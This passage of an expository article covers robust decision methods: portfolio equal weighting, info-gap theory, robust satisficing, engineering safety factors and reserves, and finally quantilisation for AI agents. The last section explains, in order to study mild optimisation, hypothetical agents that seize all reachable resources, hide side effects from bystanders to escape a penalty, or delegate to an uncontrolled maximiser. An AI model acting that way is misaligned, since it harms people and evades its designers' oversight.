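| Country indices | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| US share portfolios and four market factors | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

With perfect estimates, optimisation would have achieved roughly two or three times the equal split's ratio on two of these datasets, but the loss from estimation error was larger than this gain.

In the industry data, individual weights ranged from about −38,000 to +9,700 times the investor's wealth. The weights were this extreme partly because DeMiguel and colleagues divided them by their sum, which can be close to zero, to get a portfolio of risky assets only. However, they report similar results when the portfolio could also include a risk-free asset.

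Several of the 14 models already included some protection against estimation error. One shrank the estimated returns towards a common value, by 31% to 66% depending on the data, but its portfolio weights remained extreme, and it beat the equal split on only one dataset. Models that minimised variance without using the estimated returns did better, especially with a ban on short selling. Such a ban is a form of shrinkage, because when it stops the investor from short selling an asset, it has the same effect as raising that asset's expected return in the unrestricted model.

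The researchers also considered a worst-case robust portfolio but did not report its results separately. This portfolio is a weighted average of the mean-variance and minimum-variance portfolios, so they inferred that its performance must lie between the two. That inference is doubtful, because a mixture of two portfolios can do better than either.

#### How much data optimisation needs

The draft also works out how many months of data the mean-variance model needs. Suppose the investor knows Σ and has to estimate only the expected returns of N assets from M months of data. With perfect information, the best portfolio has a utility of S²/2γ, where S is its Sharpe ratio. Errors in the estimated returns reduce this by N/(2γM) on average. An equal split with the best overall amount invested has a utility of Sₑ²/2γ, where Sₑ is its own Sharpe ratio. Optimisation therefore wins only if

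M > N / (S² − Sₑ²).

For 25 assets with monthly Sharpe ratios of 0.15 and 0.12, this requires 3,086 months, or 257 years. DeMiguel and colleagues put the requirement at more than 3,000 months for 25 assets and more than 6,000 for 50 when Σ is also estimated and the inputs are based on the US stock market.

The blog post *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* discusses a popular version of this result, that an investor with fifty funds needs about 500 years of data. The post points out that the underlying research is messier. The formula applies to the plain mean-variance model, which treats past averages as accurate forecasts. In simulations, models that hedge against estimation error needed somewhat less data, though still a great deal.

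### Optimisers that win

Tu and Zhou (2011), in *Markowitz meets Talmud*, mixed the two approaches, putting a share δ of the portfolio into an optimised rule and 1 − δ into the equal split. The equal split has no random error but is usually some distance from the true optimum. The optimised rule is right on average but noisy. If B measures the harm from the equal split's bias and E the harm from the optimised rule's noise, the expected loss is proportional to

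(1 − δ)²B + δ²E,

which is lowest at δ = B/(B + E). This has the same form as the weight w in the Bayesian correction. If B and E are equal, a half-and-half mixture loses half as much as either rule alone.

The investor has to estimate δ too, but that is only one number. In simulations with 25 assets and 120 months of data, the equal split had a risk-adjusted return of 3.85% a year. The four optimised rules did as follows:

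| Optimised rule | Alone | Mixed with the equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean-variance | −81.09% | 3.84% |
| Jorion | −7.85% | 5.79% |
| MacKinlay and Pástor | 1.78% | 1.86% |
| Kan and Zhou | 1.61% | 5.09% |

Two of the mixtures clearly beat the equal split, so the data did contain useful information about returns, but the optimisation had to give it limited weight. The simulated market also followed the same rules throughout, unlike real markets.

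Mynbayeva, Lamb and Zhao (2021) found evidence that shrinking the estimated covariances improves performance. Michaud and Michaud (2008), in *Estimation Error and Portfolio Optimization*, favour resampling, in which the investor simulates many alternative histories, optimises for each and averages the resulting portfolios.

*The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the original comparison with data up to 2023, including the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. More strategies beat the equal split than before, but none did so systematically, even with longer estimation windows or holding periods. The ranking could also depend on the performance measure. On the dataset with 24 assets, the plain mean-variance portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42, against 0.19 for the equal split. But its certainty-equivalent return was lower,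 at 0.34% a month against 0.80%, because that measure penalises large swings in wealth more heavily.

The equal split uses no data on returns, so noise in that data cannot affect it. But someone has to choose the list of assets, and most of the assets in these tests were themselves diversified portfolios. Equal weights do little harm when the options are all reasonable and fairly similar. The results are not evidence that equal weights would also do little harm if the list included some very bad options.

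### Satisficing

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficing" in the 1950s to describe how people choose when they cannot compare every option. They set an aspiration level, examine options one at a time and take the first that reaches it. They raise the level if good options prove easy to find and lower it if not. Simon was concerned with the limits of human knowledge and calculation, but some researchers have since proposed satisficing as a design for AI agents.

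The optimizer's curse still applies when the chooser stops at "good enough". Suppose every option is worth zero, each estimate has a standard normal error, and the chooser takes the first option with an estimate above 0.5. The search takes about three options on average, and the accepted estimate is too high by an average of 1.14. Picking the best of three gives a smaller average overestimate, 0.85. Using a threshold tends to select overestimated options, just as picking the maximum does, and a higher threshold strengthens this effect.

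### Info-gap theory

Ben-Haim's info-gap theory also starts from a target, but it asks how wrong the estimates could be before a plan missed it. Suppose an option has an estimated value V, and s is the scale of its possible error. If the true value can be anywhere within h·s of the estimate, the worst value is V − hs. The option's robustness to missing a target T is the largest h for which the worst value still reaches T:

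robustness = (V − T)/s.

Ben-Haim recommends the option with the greatest robustness. If the company needs to earn $5 million, refurbishing the old plant has a robustness of (8 − 5)/1 = 3, and building the new one has (10 − 5)/4 = 1.25. With a target of $7.5 million, the figures are 0.5 and 0.625, so the recommendation switches to the new plant. An option's robustness is zero when the target equals its estimate, so a company that insists on the full $10 million has no margin for error.

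The method needs no prior, but it can mislead a company that has one. If errors are normal and centred on the estimates, the most robust option is also the most likely to reach the target. But a high estimate from a rough study is probably too high. With the prior from the earlier example, the refurbishment has a 46% chance of earning $7.5 million and the new plant only 20%, although info-gap theory ranks the new plant higher.

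#### Is it a local form of maximin?

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that info-gap theory is a version of Wald's maximin rule. The planner solves

maximise h subject to value(x, v) ≥ T for every v within h of the estimate,

which is a robust counterpart in which the size of the uncertainty set has become a decision variable.

Sniedovich also objects that the analysis is local. It searches outwards from the estimate and stops at the first failure, yet Ben-Haim offers it for severe uncertainty, when the estimate may be far from the truth. Suppose the estimate is 100, but the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 1,000. One plan meets the target only between 90 and 110. Another meets it everywhere except between 108 and 109. Under info-gap theory the first plan is better, because it tolerates an error of 10 and the second tolerates only 8.

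Ben-Haim replies that the method is not a worst-case analysis of outcomes. Under severe uncertainty there may be no limit to how bad things could get, so maximin over every possibility would be useless. Info-gap theory instead requires an acceptable outcome and sets no limit on h in advance. This explains why someone might prefer it to maximin over a fixed set, but the constrained problem above is still a maximin problem. The reply also does not answer the objection about locality. Finding that a plan fails after a 2% error is useful even if the estimate is poor, but finding that it survives a 10% error is little reassurance when a 500% error is plausible.

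### Robust satisficing

Long, Sim and Zhou (2021), in *Robust Satisficing*, apply a similar idea to probability distributions, but limit how far a plan can miss its target at every distance from the data. The planner chooses an acceptable average cost T and solves

minimise k subject to E_Q[cost(x)] ≤ T + k·d(Q, P) for every distribution Q,

where P is the recorded distribution and d is a distance such as the Wasserstein distance. The number k is the plan's fragility. It limits how much the average cost can exceed the target for each unit of distance between the recorded distribution and the true one. There is no ambiguity set, so the limit applies however far the true distribution is from the data.

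Suppose the electricity supplier knows that demand cannot exceed 130 megawatt-hours. For the three recorded demands, an order of 120 megawatt-hours has the lowest average cost, $6,000. If the supplier sets a cost target of $6,200, the least fragile order is 124, with a fragility of $120 per megawatt-hour of Wasserstein distance. A target of $6,500 allows an order of 130, which reduces the fragility to zero.

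With a Wasserstein ball, the best order for the same problem changes more abruptly. It is 120 for any radius below 2.5 and 130 for any radius above it. Long and colleagues found similar jumps in their simulations. Small changes in the radius could lead to very different plans, but results changed smoothly with the target. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) adds that a radius is hard to translate into real-world terms, whereas a target is simply an anticipated cost.

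A target can still be badly chosen. If it is too ambitious, no plan meets it even on the recorded data. If it is easy enough to meet in the worst case, the minimum fragility is zero, as *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) notes for a related method. Several plans may then tie at zero. With a budget of $6,600, the supplier could order 130, 131 or 132 with no fragility, although ordering more than 130 only wastes money.

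Robust satisficing can also lead investors to the equal split. Long and colleagues consider the case where returns have no upper or lower limit and the investor measures distance by adding up the changes in all the returns. They show that, among the portfolios that meet the return target and a limit on CVaR in the recorded data, the least fragile is the one whose largest weight is smallest. If the equal split meets both conditions, it is optimal. A more ambitious target forces the investor to concentrate on fewer assets.

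In a test on ten simulated stocks with 30 observations, the ordinary optimised portfolio was supposed to keep CVaR below 10%, but its CVaR reached 25% on new data. The robust satisficing portfolios often had a lower CVaR than distributionally robust ones with the same average return, although the two methods performed similarly with 300 observations and a loose CVaR limit. In a second test, on stocking 20 shops from five past records of demand, robust satisficing had lower costs both on average and in bad cases. These comparisons cover a range of targets and radii, so they show what a planner could achieve with a good target, but provide less evidence about whether planners would choose one.

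### Robustness is still an objective

Any order from 108 to 124 would meet the electricity supplier's $6,200 target on the recorded demands. A satisficer in Simon's sense could stop at any of these orders, but robust satisficing selects 124 because it maximises robustness to error.

Like worst-case optimisation, a search for robustness favours options whose possible errors someone has understated. In info-gap theory, halving an option's error scale doubles its apparent robustness. Robust satisficing also leaves no room for concerns outside the model, even when the target is modest. If the drug company accepted a profit below the maximum, its managers could use the slack to keep a reserve for hospitals, but robust satisficing would use it to make the profit target safer.

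## Safety factors, reserves and margins in engineering

Most practising engineers follow a published rule that specifies how much strength, spare capacity or distance to add. They then look for the cheapest design that satisfies the rule, not the most robust one. A safety factor is a multiplier, so a bridge with a factor of 2 should carry twice the greatest load it will meet. A safety margin, as Hansson (2006) uses the term in *Safe Design*, adds a fixed amount, such as the minimum distance between two aircraft in flight.

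### The 1.5 factor on aircraft loads

An aircraft's limit load is the largest load its designers expect it to meet in service. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2010), designers of large aircraft must multiply this load by 1.5 unless another rule specifies otherwise. The result is the ultimate load, which the structure must withstand without breaking.

The safety factor of 1.5 for aircraft came from experience rather than theory. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, trace it to the US Air Corps, which adopted it for tail loads in 1930 and as a general requirement in 1934. The nominal factor in the early 1920s had been 2. By the 1930s, aircraft whose designs implied a factor of about 1.5 were flying safely, and engineers kept that value. The Air Corps adopted the tail rule before it began using the aluminium alloy whose properties,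 according to a popular story, gave rise to the factor.

According to Zipay and colleagues, all NASA engineers, the factor covers loads above the limit, the extra bending that such loads cause, and parts that are slightly thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. They insist it does not cover mistakes in the analysis, bad design, weak batches of material or manufacturing errors. Aerospace engineers handle those separately, for example by using statistically conservative values for each alloy's strength and inspecting the finished parts.

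Hansson's wider list, which he attributes to standard accounts of structural mechanics, includes materials that are weaker than expected, imperfect theories of failure, unknown ways of failing, and human error. The two lists conflict less than they seem to, because extra strength helps whatever the cause of the trouble. A wing with a safety factor of 1.5 may well survive a design mistake, but a designer who counts on the factor to absorb mistakes has less of it left for a severe gust. Zipay and colleagues call it "serendipitous" when the factor makes up for a manufacturing error.

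Lowering the safety factor would save less weight than many engineers expect. A factor of 1.4 would reduce structural weight by about 4%, and 1.25 would reduce it by about 10.5%. These figures come from a formula based on aluminium aircraft built between 1930 and 1950, so they may not hold for modern composite airframes.

The NASA engineers also offer a simple model of the effect on safety. They assume that loads are normally distributed around zero, that the limit load is three standard deviations from zero, and that every airframe breaks at exactly its ultimate load. With a factor of 1.5, the airframe fails at 4.5 standard deviations, a level that about 3.4 loads in a million exceed. With 1.4 the figure is 13 in a million, and with 1.25 it is 88. Reducing the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 to save 4% in weight would therefore make failure about four times as likely, although this ratio depends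 on the shape of the distribution far beyond most of the data.

In rare cases, the loads on an aircraft exceed the design limit. In 1966 a Boeing 707 broke up over Japan in a gust that investigators estimated was considerably above that limit. In 1985 a Boeing 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, and the crew recovered control after forces of up to 5g. The limit load for airliner manoeuvres is usually about 2.5g, so the required safety factor alone may not explain why the 747 held together.

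#### Lower factors with more information

NASA generally uses a safety factor of 1.4 for spacecraft. The figure comes from a study of the booster for the X-20, a planned military spaceplane, where engineers paired it with a factor of 1.1 against permanent bending. Later programmes kept the 1.4 but accepted 1.0 for bending, and made up for the smaller margin by controlling the loads, for instance by updating the ascent software on the day of launch and restricting how the vehicle could fly during re-entry.

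Airliners now have a similar arrangement for failures of their control systems. Some modern aircraft use software to reduce the load on the wings in a gust, so a fault in that software can expose the structure to larger forces. Under the US aviation regulator's rule *System Safety Assessments* (FAA, 2024), the safety factor that applies after such a fault depends on how likely the fault is. To set the factor for the rest of the flight, designers multiply the fault's hourly probability by the average time the aircraft spends in that condition. The lower the result, the smaller the factor they may use. If the factor falls below 1.25, the aircraft must alert the crew, who can then fly more gently.

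The 1.5 factor still applies when all systems are working. The eCFR's *Airworthiness Standards* listed both this factor and the rule in July 2026.

### Partial factors in building codes

A single safety factor applies equally to well-known and poorly known loads. The Eurocodes, the European building codes, use separate partial factors to multiply each type of load and divide the strength of each material. The usual factors are 1.35 for permanent loads, such as the weight of the building, and 1.5 for variable loads, such as snow, wind and people. For materials, they range from 1.0 for steel to 1.5 for concrete in compression. A beam that carries 60 kilonewtons of permanent load and 40 of variable load must be able to support 60 × 1.35 + 40 × 1.5 = 141 kilonewtons, even after its strength is divided by the material factor.

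Unlike the aircraft factor, these numbers are tied to an explicit target for the reliability index, β, which the codes use to measure safety. If strength and load are normally distributed, β is the average gap between them divided by the standard deviation of that gap. The target for an ordinary building is 3.8 over 50 years, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 14,000.

Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, calculated the reliability index for 810 combinations of material, type of failure and load. With the most cautious of the three formulas that countries can choose from, the weighted average was 3.74, very close to the target. But individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, which correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 120 and 1 in 300,000, even though all the structures comply with the same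 rule.

The main reason is that one factor of 1.5 covers all variable loads, even though snow and wind are much harder to predict than the weight of furniture. Köhler and colleagues looked for the load factors that would bring every case as close as possible to 3.8. The factor for permanent loads fell to 1.19, while the others rose to 1.60 for people and furniture, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow. The standard deviation of the index across cases fell from 0.46 to 0.24. The effect on two members that each carry 100 kilonewtons is easy to work out:

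| Member | Required load, current factors | Required load, recalibrated factors |
|---|---|---|
| Light roof: 20 kN permanent, 80 kN snow | 147 kN | 212 kN |
| Heavy floor: 80 kN permanent, 20 kN people and furniture | 138 kN | 127 kN |

The current factors thus lead to more material than necessary in heavy floors and too little in light roofs. Köhler and colleagues regard the wasted material as a major obstacle to sustainable construction. Meinen and Steenbergen, in *Reliability levels obtained by Eurocode partial factor design*, recommend smaller changes in the same direction. They would lower the factor for self-weight only for materials that vary little, and slightly raise the factors for wind and snow.

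Real buildings provide only a weak check on these figures. Some countries use formulas that give an average index of about 3.5, which would make failure roughly three times as likely as the target allows. No one has reported higher failure rates there in some 20 years of use. The models may be too pessimistic, or such rare failures may be hard to count. Köhler and colleagues describe their new factors as preliminary, and *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) reports that targets and factors for the next Eurocodes are still under discussion.

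### Reserves on the power grid

Electricity supply must match demand from second to second, but a large power station can stop without warning. Grid operators therefore keep some generators running below full output, ready to make up a sudden loss. They also follow the N−1 rule, which requires the grid to keep working after losing any one component, such as a generator, transformer or power line.

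The largest credible loss usually sets the size of a power grid's reserve. In North America, the reliability body NERC requires operators to hold at least enough reserve to replace the most severe single loss, and to restore the balance within 15 minutes. In continental Europe, the European Union's System Operation Guideline of 2017 bases the fastest reserve on a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts. Operators must also hold enough slower reserve to cover the shortages in their historical records at least 99% of the time, which is a chance constraint.

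This protection can leave a lot of capacity unused. If two identical 1,000-megawatt lines link a city to a power station, the N−1 rule limits their combined flow to 1,000 megawatts, because either line may have to carry all of it. With three such lines, the limit is 2,000 megawatts out of 3,000. Reserves also have a running cost, because holding back a cheap generator means a more expensive one has to produce the difference.

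The N−1 rule works best when components fail independently. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line in England. Within moments, a large offshore wind farm, part of a gas power station and many small generators disconnected. The operator held about 1,000 megawatts of fast reserve, enough for the largest single loss it expected, but the losses totalled almost 1,900 megawatts. Automatic systems cut off more than a million customers to save the rest of the grid. A power reserve also does not protect against every kind of fault. In April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power after high voltage caused generators to disconnect in a cascade.

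#### Robust unit commitment

Many power stations take hours to start, so operators decide a day ahead which ones to run, a decision called unit commitment. In the usual method, the operator plans for the forecast demand and adds a fixed reserve for the whole region. The reserve may be in the wrong place. Suppose a city is forecast to use 500 megawatts but might need 600, and its only link to the rest of the grid can carry 500. Spare generators elsewhere would satisfy a 100-megawatt reserve requirement, but the link could not carry the extra power to the city.

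In robust unit commitment, the operator replaces the fixed reserve with an uncertainty set for demand and renewable output at each point on the grid. The schedule must allow a workable response to every case in the set, so it would include a power station inside the city. This is an adjustable robust problem, because the operator decides in advance which stations to start but sets their output after seeing the demand.

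Bertsimas, Litvinov and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Security Constrained Unit Commitment Problem*, tested the method on a model of the New England grid with 312 generating units. In their simulations, the robust schedules cost less on average than schedules with adjusted reserves, and their costs varied much less. The robust schedules saved money by avoiding the expensive emergency corrections that an unprepared operator has to make. The result depends on a sensible uncertainty set, since a very large one would keep too many power stations running. Operators still generally set reserves by rule, which is easy to audit and makes clear how much reserve they have to buy.

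### Margins in proton radiotherapy

In radiotherapy, a planner tries to give a tumour a high dose and the surrounding tissue as little as possible. The patient never lies in exactly the same position twice, so planners traditionally enlarge the target by a fixed margin on every side and give the full dose to the enlarged volume.

Van Herk and colleagues (2000) derived a widely used formula for this margin in X-ray treatment, 2.5Σ + 0.7σ, where Σ is the standard deviation of errors that persist throughout a patient's treatment and σ is the standard deviation of errors that vary from day to day. It is designed to give 90% of patients at least 95% of the prescribed dose throughout the target. Persistent errors have the larger coefficient because they shift the dose away from the same part of the tumour every time, whereas daily errors only blur it. With Σ = 2 mm and σ = 3 mm, the margin is 7.1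 mm, which makes the treated volume about 2.5 times as large for a spherical tumour 40 mm across.

The formula assumes that the pattern of dose stays fixed in space while the patient moves within it. This is roughly true of X-rays, which pass through the body. Protons stop at a depth that depends on the tissue in their path. This lets planners spare the tissue behind the tumour, but they know the depth only approximately. Many clinics have allowed for an error of 3.5% of the depth plus 1 to 3 mm, or 8 to 10 mm for a tumour 200 mm deep. A small shift of the patient can also replace soft tissue with bone in the protons' path and change where they stop.

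A margin around the tumour cannot correct every error of this kind. Suppose one beam enters from the left and treats the left half of the tumour, while another enters from the right and treats the right half. If both stop 3 mm short, a strip 6 mm wide in the middle receives almost no dose, however large the outer margin is. If each beam's dose instead fades over 40 mm, so that the two overlap, the same error reduces the dose in the middle by only 15%.

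Robust planning can find such arrangements. The planner specifies a set of errors, such as shifts in each direction and protons that travel too far or stop short, and the program looks for beams that treat the tumour itself acceptably in every case. In *Effectiveness of robust optimization in intensity-modulated proton therapy planning for head and neck cancers*, Liu and colleagues (2013) made two plans for each of 14 patients, one robust and one with a conventional margin. On average, the robust plans covered the tumour better in the worst case. They also covered it better when there were no errors, with an equal or lower dose to nearby sensitive organs.

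Robustness therefore involved no loss in plan quality compared with the old margin, and possibly a gain, though it may have involved a loss compared with a plan that had no protection. The study compared calculated doses and did not measure whether more patients recovered. Robust optimisation is now common for treatments of this type, but planners still have to choose how large an error to include, and they often use the same few millimetres and 3.5% as before. If a patient loses weight or the tumour shrinks by more than the chosen cases allow, clinics take new scans and make a new plan.

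### Back-off in process control

A chemical plant often makes the most money at the edge of what is safe or permitted, for example at the highest temperature its reactor can tolerate. The temperature fluctuates, so operators aim some distance below the limit. Control engineers call this distance the back-off.

Suppose the limit is 200°C. The thermometer reading varies around its target with a standard deviation of 3°C, and the true temperature differs from the reading by an independent error with a standard deviation of 4°C. The true temperature then has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5°C. If the errors are normal and the plant may exceed the limit 1% of the time, the back-off is 2.33 × 5 = 11.6°C, and operators aim for 188.4°C.

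A better thermometer, with an error of 2°C, reduces the back-off to 8.4°C. If each extra degree is worth $40,000 a year, this improvement is worth about $130,000 a year. Halving the error again, to 1°C, gains only one more degree, because most of the remaining variation comes from the process, and engineers need a better controller to reduce it.

Of all the margins in this section, back-off is the easiest to set well. Engineers can measure the fluctuations every minute, they know what each degree costs, and they can quickly correct a target that turns out to be wrong. But they use the better thermometer to increase profit by moving the target closer to the limit, so the plant still exceeds that limit 1% of the time. Hansson mentions that drivers have similarly been known to go faster or brake later in cars with better brakes.

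### Safety factors or probabilities?

Some engineers would like to do without safety factors. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* (1962) argues that strength and load both vary, so no single value of their ratio has any engineering significance, and only the probability of failure measures safety. For example, two beams with an average strength of 150 and an average load of 100 both have a safety factor of 1.5. If the first beam's strength and load each have a standard deviation of 10, it fails about once in 5,000 cases. The second beam, with standard deviations of 25 for strength and 20 for load, fails about once in 17.

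Hansson replies that engineers often do not know the probabilities that matter. Two distributions may fit a material's test results equally well but imply very different probabilities of extreme values. Suppose a material has an average strength of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. A lognormal and a gamma distribution, two common choices, both imply that 15–16% of samples are weaker than 80. But the chance that a sample is weaker than 40 is 3 in a million under the lognormal and 47 in a million under the gamma. Few laboratories test enough samples to tell which is right.

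He also points out that a calculation cannot easily allow for the chance that it is wrong. Suppose a shipbuilder presents an analysis showing that a new ship is practically unsinkable, so that lifeboats would cost over $1 billion per life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should still install the lifeboats, because the analysis may be wrong. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that probabilistic design and safety factors complement each other. Probabilities help engineers set priorities and compare safety measures, while safety factors deal with dangers that have no meaningful probability.

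Critics can accept that such dangers exist and still object that this doesn't show how large the factor should be. The history of one NASA rule supports this objection. Early in the Space Shuttle programme, engineers agreed that a factor of 2.0 could justify certain modifications to payloads that had already passed strength tests. The requirements for the International Space Station also allowed 2.0 for some untested structures. According to Zipay and colleagues, 2.0 then often became the de facto rule for untested structures in general. They argue that no factor by itself removes the need for testing, and that engineers must decide case by case.

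Brehm and Hertle (2021), in *Enhancement of structural safety by safety factors*, argue that most structural failures result from human error, which safety factors do not cover. This contradicts Hansson's list, but both sides are partly right, because a factor of 1.5 can save a beam whose designer calculated only two-thirds of the true load, but not one whose builder left out the bolts. For errors like missing bolts, inspections and independent design checks are likely to do more good than extra steel.

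Probabilistic methods involve arbitrary choices of their own. According to *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design*, two codes that are about equally justifiable can imply costs of failure that differ by several orders of magnitude. The partial factors in the Eurocodes are a compromise, because designers use simple multipliers that code-writers can check against a target probability. Larsen and Raju propose a similar system for aerospace in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*.

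#### A safety factor for probabilities

Risk analysts can also estimate how much risk their calculations tend to miss. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, took the Space Shuttle's final risk model and removed what engineers had learned from the shuttle's two fatal accidents. They concluded that just before the first accident, on the 25th flight, the true risk was about five times what a detailed analysis at the time would have predicted.

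Nuclear power gives a similar ratio. A major study in 1975 predicted one core meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012, there had been three core-melt accidents worldwide in about 15,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. Three accidents are not many, but if the prediction had been right, the chance of at least three would have been only about 4%. The comparison is also imperfect because the study covered American reactors, and one of the accidents was at Chernobyl.

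Benjamin and colleagues therefore recommend a margin on the calculated probability. For a new and complex system built under time pressure, they suggest assuming that unrecognised risks are about four times as large as the known ones. If the acceptable chance of losing a crew is 1 in 100, the known risk must then be no more than 1 in 500. They suggest a ratio of about one for a familiar design built without much time pressure, and as much as nine for new technology built in extreme haste.

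The margin shrinks as a system flies more. Among launch systems with at least five flights, 28% of the first five launches failed, against a long-run average of about 7% across all the systems studied. For four well-documented rockets, including the Shuttle, the total risk halved about every 40 flights, because engineers found and fixed the cause of each failure. Benjamin and colleagues would drop the margin after 125 flights with a stable record. Their ratios, which they present as a guide to typical sizes, come from a handful of programmes. The method also requires a record of failures in comparable systems, which does not exist for the first system of its kind.

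### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, opened in July 1940 with a main span of 2,800 feet. An early design had trusses 25 feet deep to stiffen the deck. Leon Moisseiff, a leading designer of suspension bridges, replaced them with solid girders only 8 feet deep, which were much cheaper. The design calculations treated the wind as a steady sideways push, and the bridge was strong enough to resist that push safely.

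The deck moved up and down in light winds from the start. On 7 November 1940, in a wind of about 42 miles per hour, it began to twist from side to side, and about an hour later the main span fell into the water. A steady wind of that speed exerts less than a fifth of the pressure of a 100-mile-per-hour wind, so the wind load was far below the limit in the calculations.

The bridge failed through flutter. As the deck twisted, it changed the flow of air around it, and the altered flow pushed the deck further in the direction it was already moving. With each twist, the deck took in more energy from the wind than the structure could absorb, so the motion grew. Extra strength gives little protection against motion that keeps growing. If each twist is 5% larger than the last and takes five seconds, the motion doubles in about 70 seconds, so a bridge twice as strong would last about a minute longer.

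The engineers had judged the wind speed and the strength of the steel correctly, but their calculations had no term for the forces that destroyed the bridge. Neither more precise data on steady wind pressure nor a probabilistic analysis of the same load would have revealed the danger. Resistance to steady wind had been a reasonable proxy for safety when suspension bridges were wide and heavy, because such decks were usually stiff enough to resist twisting as well. By looking for the cheapest deck that met the static requirement, the designers removed stiffness that the requirement did not cover. The span was 72 times the width of the deck, compared with 47 times for the Golden Gate Bridge.

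People had noticed the bridge moving, and F. B. Farquharson, an engineer at the University of Washington, was already testing models of it. Days before the collapse, he had worked out possible remedies, such as cutting holes in the girders or adding curved panels to smooth the flow of air. Engineers tested the replacement's design in a wind tunnel. The new bridge opened in 1950 with a wider deck and open trusses 33 feet deep.

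## Quantilisation and other forms of mild optimisation

AI can go wrong in the same way as the design of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned that an optimiser whose objective depends on only some of the variables will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those others. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) quotes this warning. One response it proposes is to build agents that do not try so hard, a problem it calls mild optimisation.

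Taylor and colleagues illustrate the need for mild optimisation with paperclips. A capable AI system told to make as many paperclips as possible might use every resource it can reach. Asking for exactly 1,000 does not solve the problem, because the system can keep spending resources to become more certain that it has made 1,000 and that its sensors are working. If the designers add a penalty for side effects, the system may work to keep bystanders from noticing it. In each case, the designers would prefer a plan that achieves the goal fairly well, with fairly high probability, and then stops. Taylor and colleagues observed that many AI systems of the time were mild only because they lacked the resources and ability to optimise harder. Designers cannot rely on those limits as systems improve.

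### Why a threshold is not enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested satisficing for AI agents. It works if the agent's search reaches an easy plan before an extreme one, but the threshold rules out only plans that achieve too little. Suppose the agent has to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a probability of at least 99.9%. As Taylor and colleagues point out, the first plan it considers might be to make as many as is physically possible. That plan meets the threshold, so a satisficer can accept it.

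A satisficer could also build a second AI system that maximises and leave the work to it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) calls this an obvious objection to satisficing, since maximising is an effective way to reach a target. It summarises a paper by Jessica Taylor, who proposed a different kind of agent, the quantiliser, which also accepts less than the best but draws its actions from a distribution in which extreme plans are rare.

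### How a quantiliser works

The designers supply a proxy, a base distribution over actions and a fraction q. The base distribution might describe how likely a person is to take each action in the same situation. The agent then takes three steps:

1. It ranks the actions by their expected proxy value.
2. It keeps the highest-ranked actions whose base probabilities add up to q. If the last action would take the total above q, it counts only part of that action's probability.
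3. It picks one of these actions at random, with its base probability divided by q.

With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, its choice approaches the best action that has any probability under that distribution. If q is not too small, designers can approximate the procedure by sampling. For example, the agent can draw 1,000 actions from the base distribution, score them all and pick one of the best ten at random, which makes it roughly a 1% quantiliser.

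The safety guarantee concerns a hidden cost, meaning any harm that the proxy leaves out. Write p(a) for the base probability of action a, P(a) for the quantiliser's probability of choosing it, and c(a) for its hidden cost, which is zero or more. Dividing the kept probabilities by q, and setting the others to zero, means that for every action

P(a) ≤ p(a)/q.

Since no cost is negative, multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

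Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(a)c(a).

The expected hidden cost of a quantiliser is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This limit is ten times for a 10% quantiliser and a hundred times for a 1% quantiliser. The designers need to believe that the cost is small on average under the base distribution, but they do not need to know what it is or which actions carry it. Quantilising also achieves the highest expected proxy value of any strategy with the same limit for every possible cost.

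The same inequality limits the chance that a quantiliser delegates to an uncontrolled maximiser. Suppose that one in a million plans in the base distribution involves building one. A 1% quantiliser then has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing such a plan in each decision, however well the plan scores. If people build such systems often, the limit gives little protection.

### A worked example

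Suppose an agent has 1,000 actions, all equally likely under the base distribution, with proxy values from 1 to 1,000. The average hidden harm per action is at most 0.1, so the total is at most 100. In the worst case, all of that harm comes from actions the agent might choose.

If the agent picks at random from the top m actions, its average proxy value is 1,000 − (m − 1)/2 and its expected hidden cost is at most 100/m. It can therefore guarantee an expected true value of

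1,000.5 − m/2 − 100/m.

This is highest when m is close to √200, or about 14.

| Strategy | Average proxy value | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Top 14 actions | 993.5 | 7.1 | 986.4 |
| Top 10% | 950.5 | 1 | 949.5 |
| Base distribution | 500.5 | 0.1 | 500.4 |

The maximiser might put all its probability on the one action that causes all the harm. Spreading the choice over 14 actions gives up 6.5 points of proxy value but removes about 93 points of possible harm.

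The best m depends on the assumed cost, but a moderate error in that assumption lowers the guarantee only slightly. If the average hidden cost is really 1, ten times the assumed figure, the top 14 actions still guarantee 922, compared with 956 for the top 45, which would have been the best choice, while the maximiser's guarantee falls to zero.

Quantilisation works well with these proxy values because the top few are almost equal. If one action had a proxy value of 1,000 and all the others had zero, spreading the choice over m actions would divide both the benefit and the possible loss by m. The maximiser would then have the best guarantee, at 900.

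### Hidden benefits as well as hidden costs

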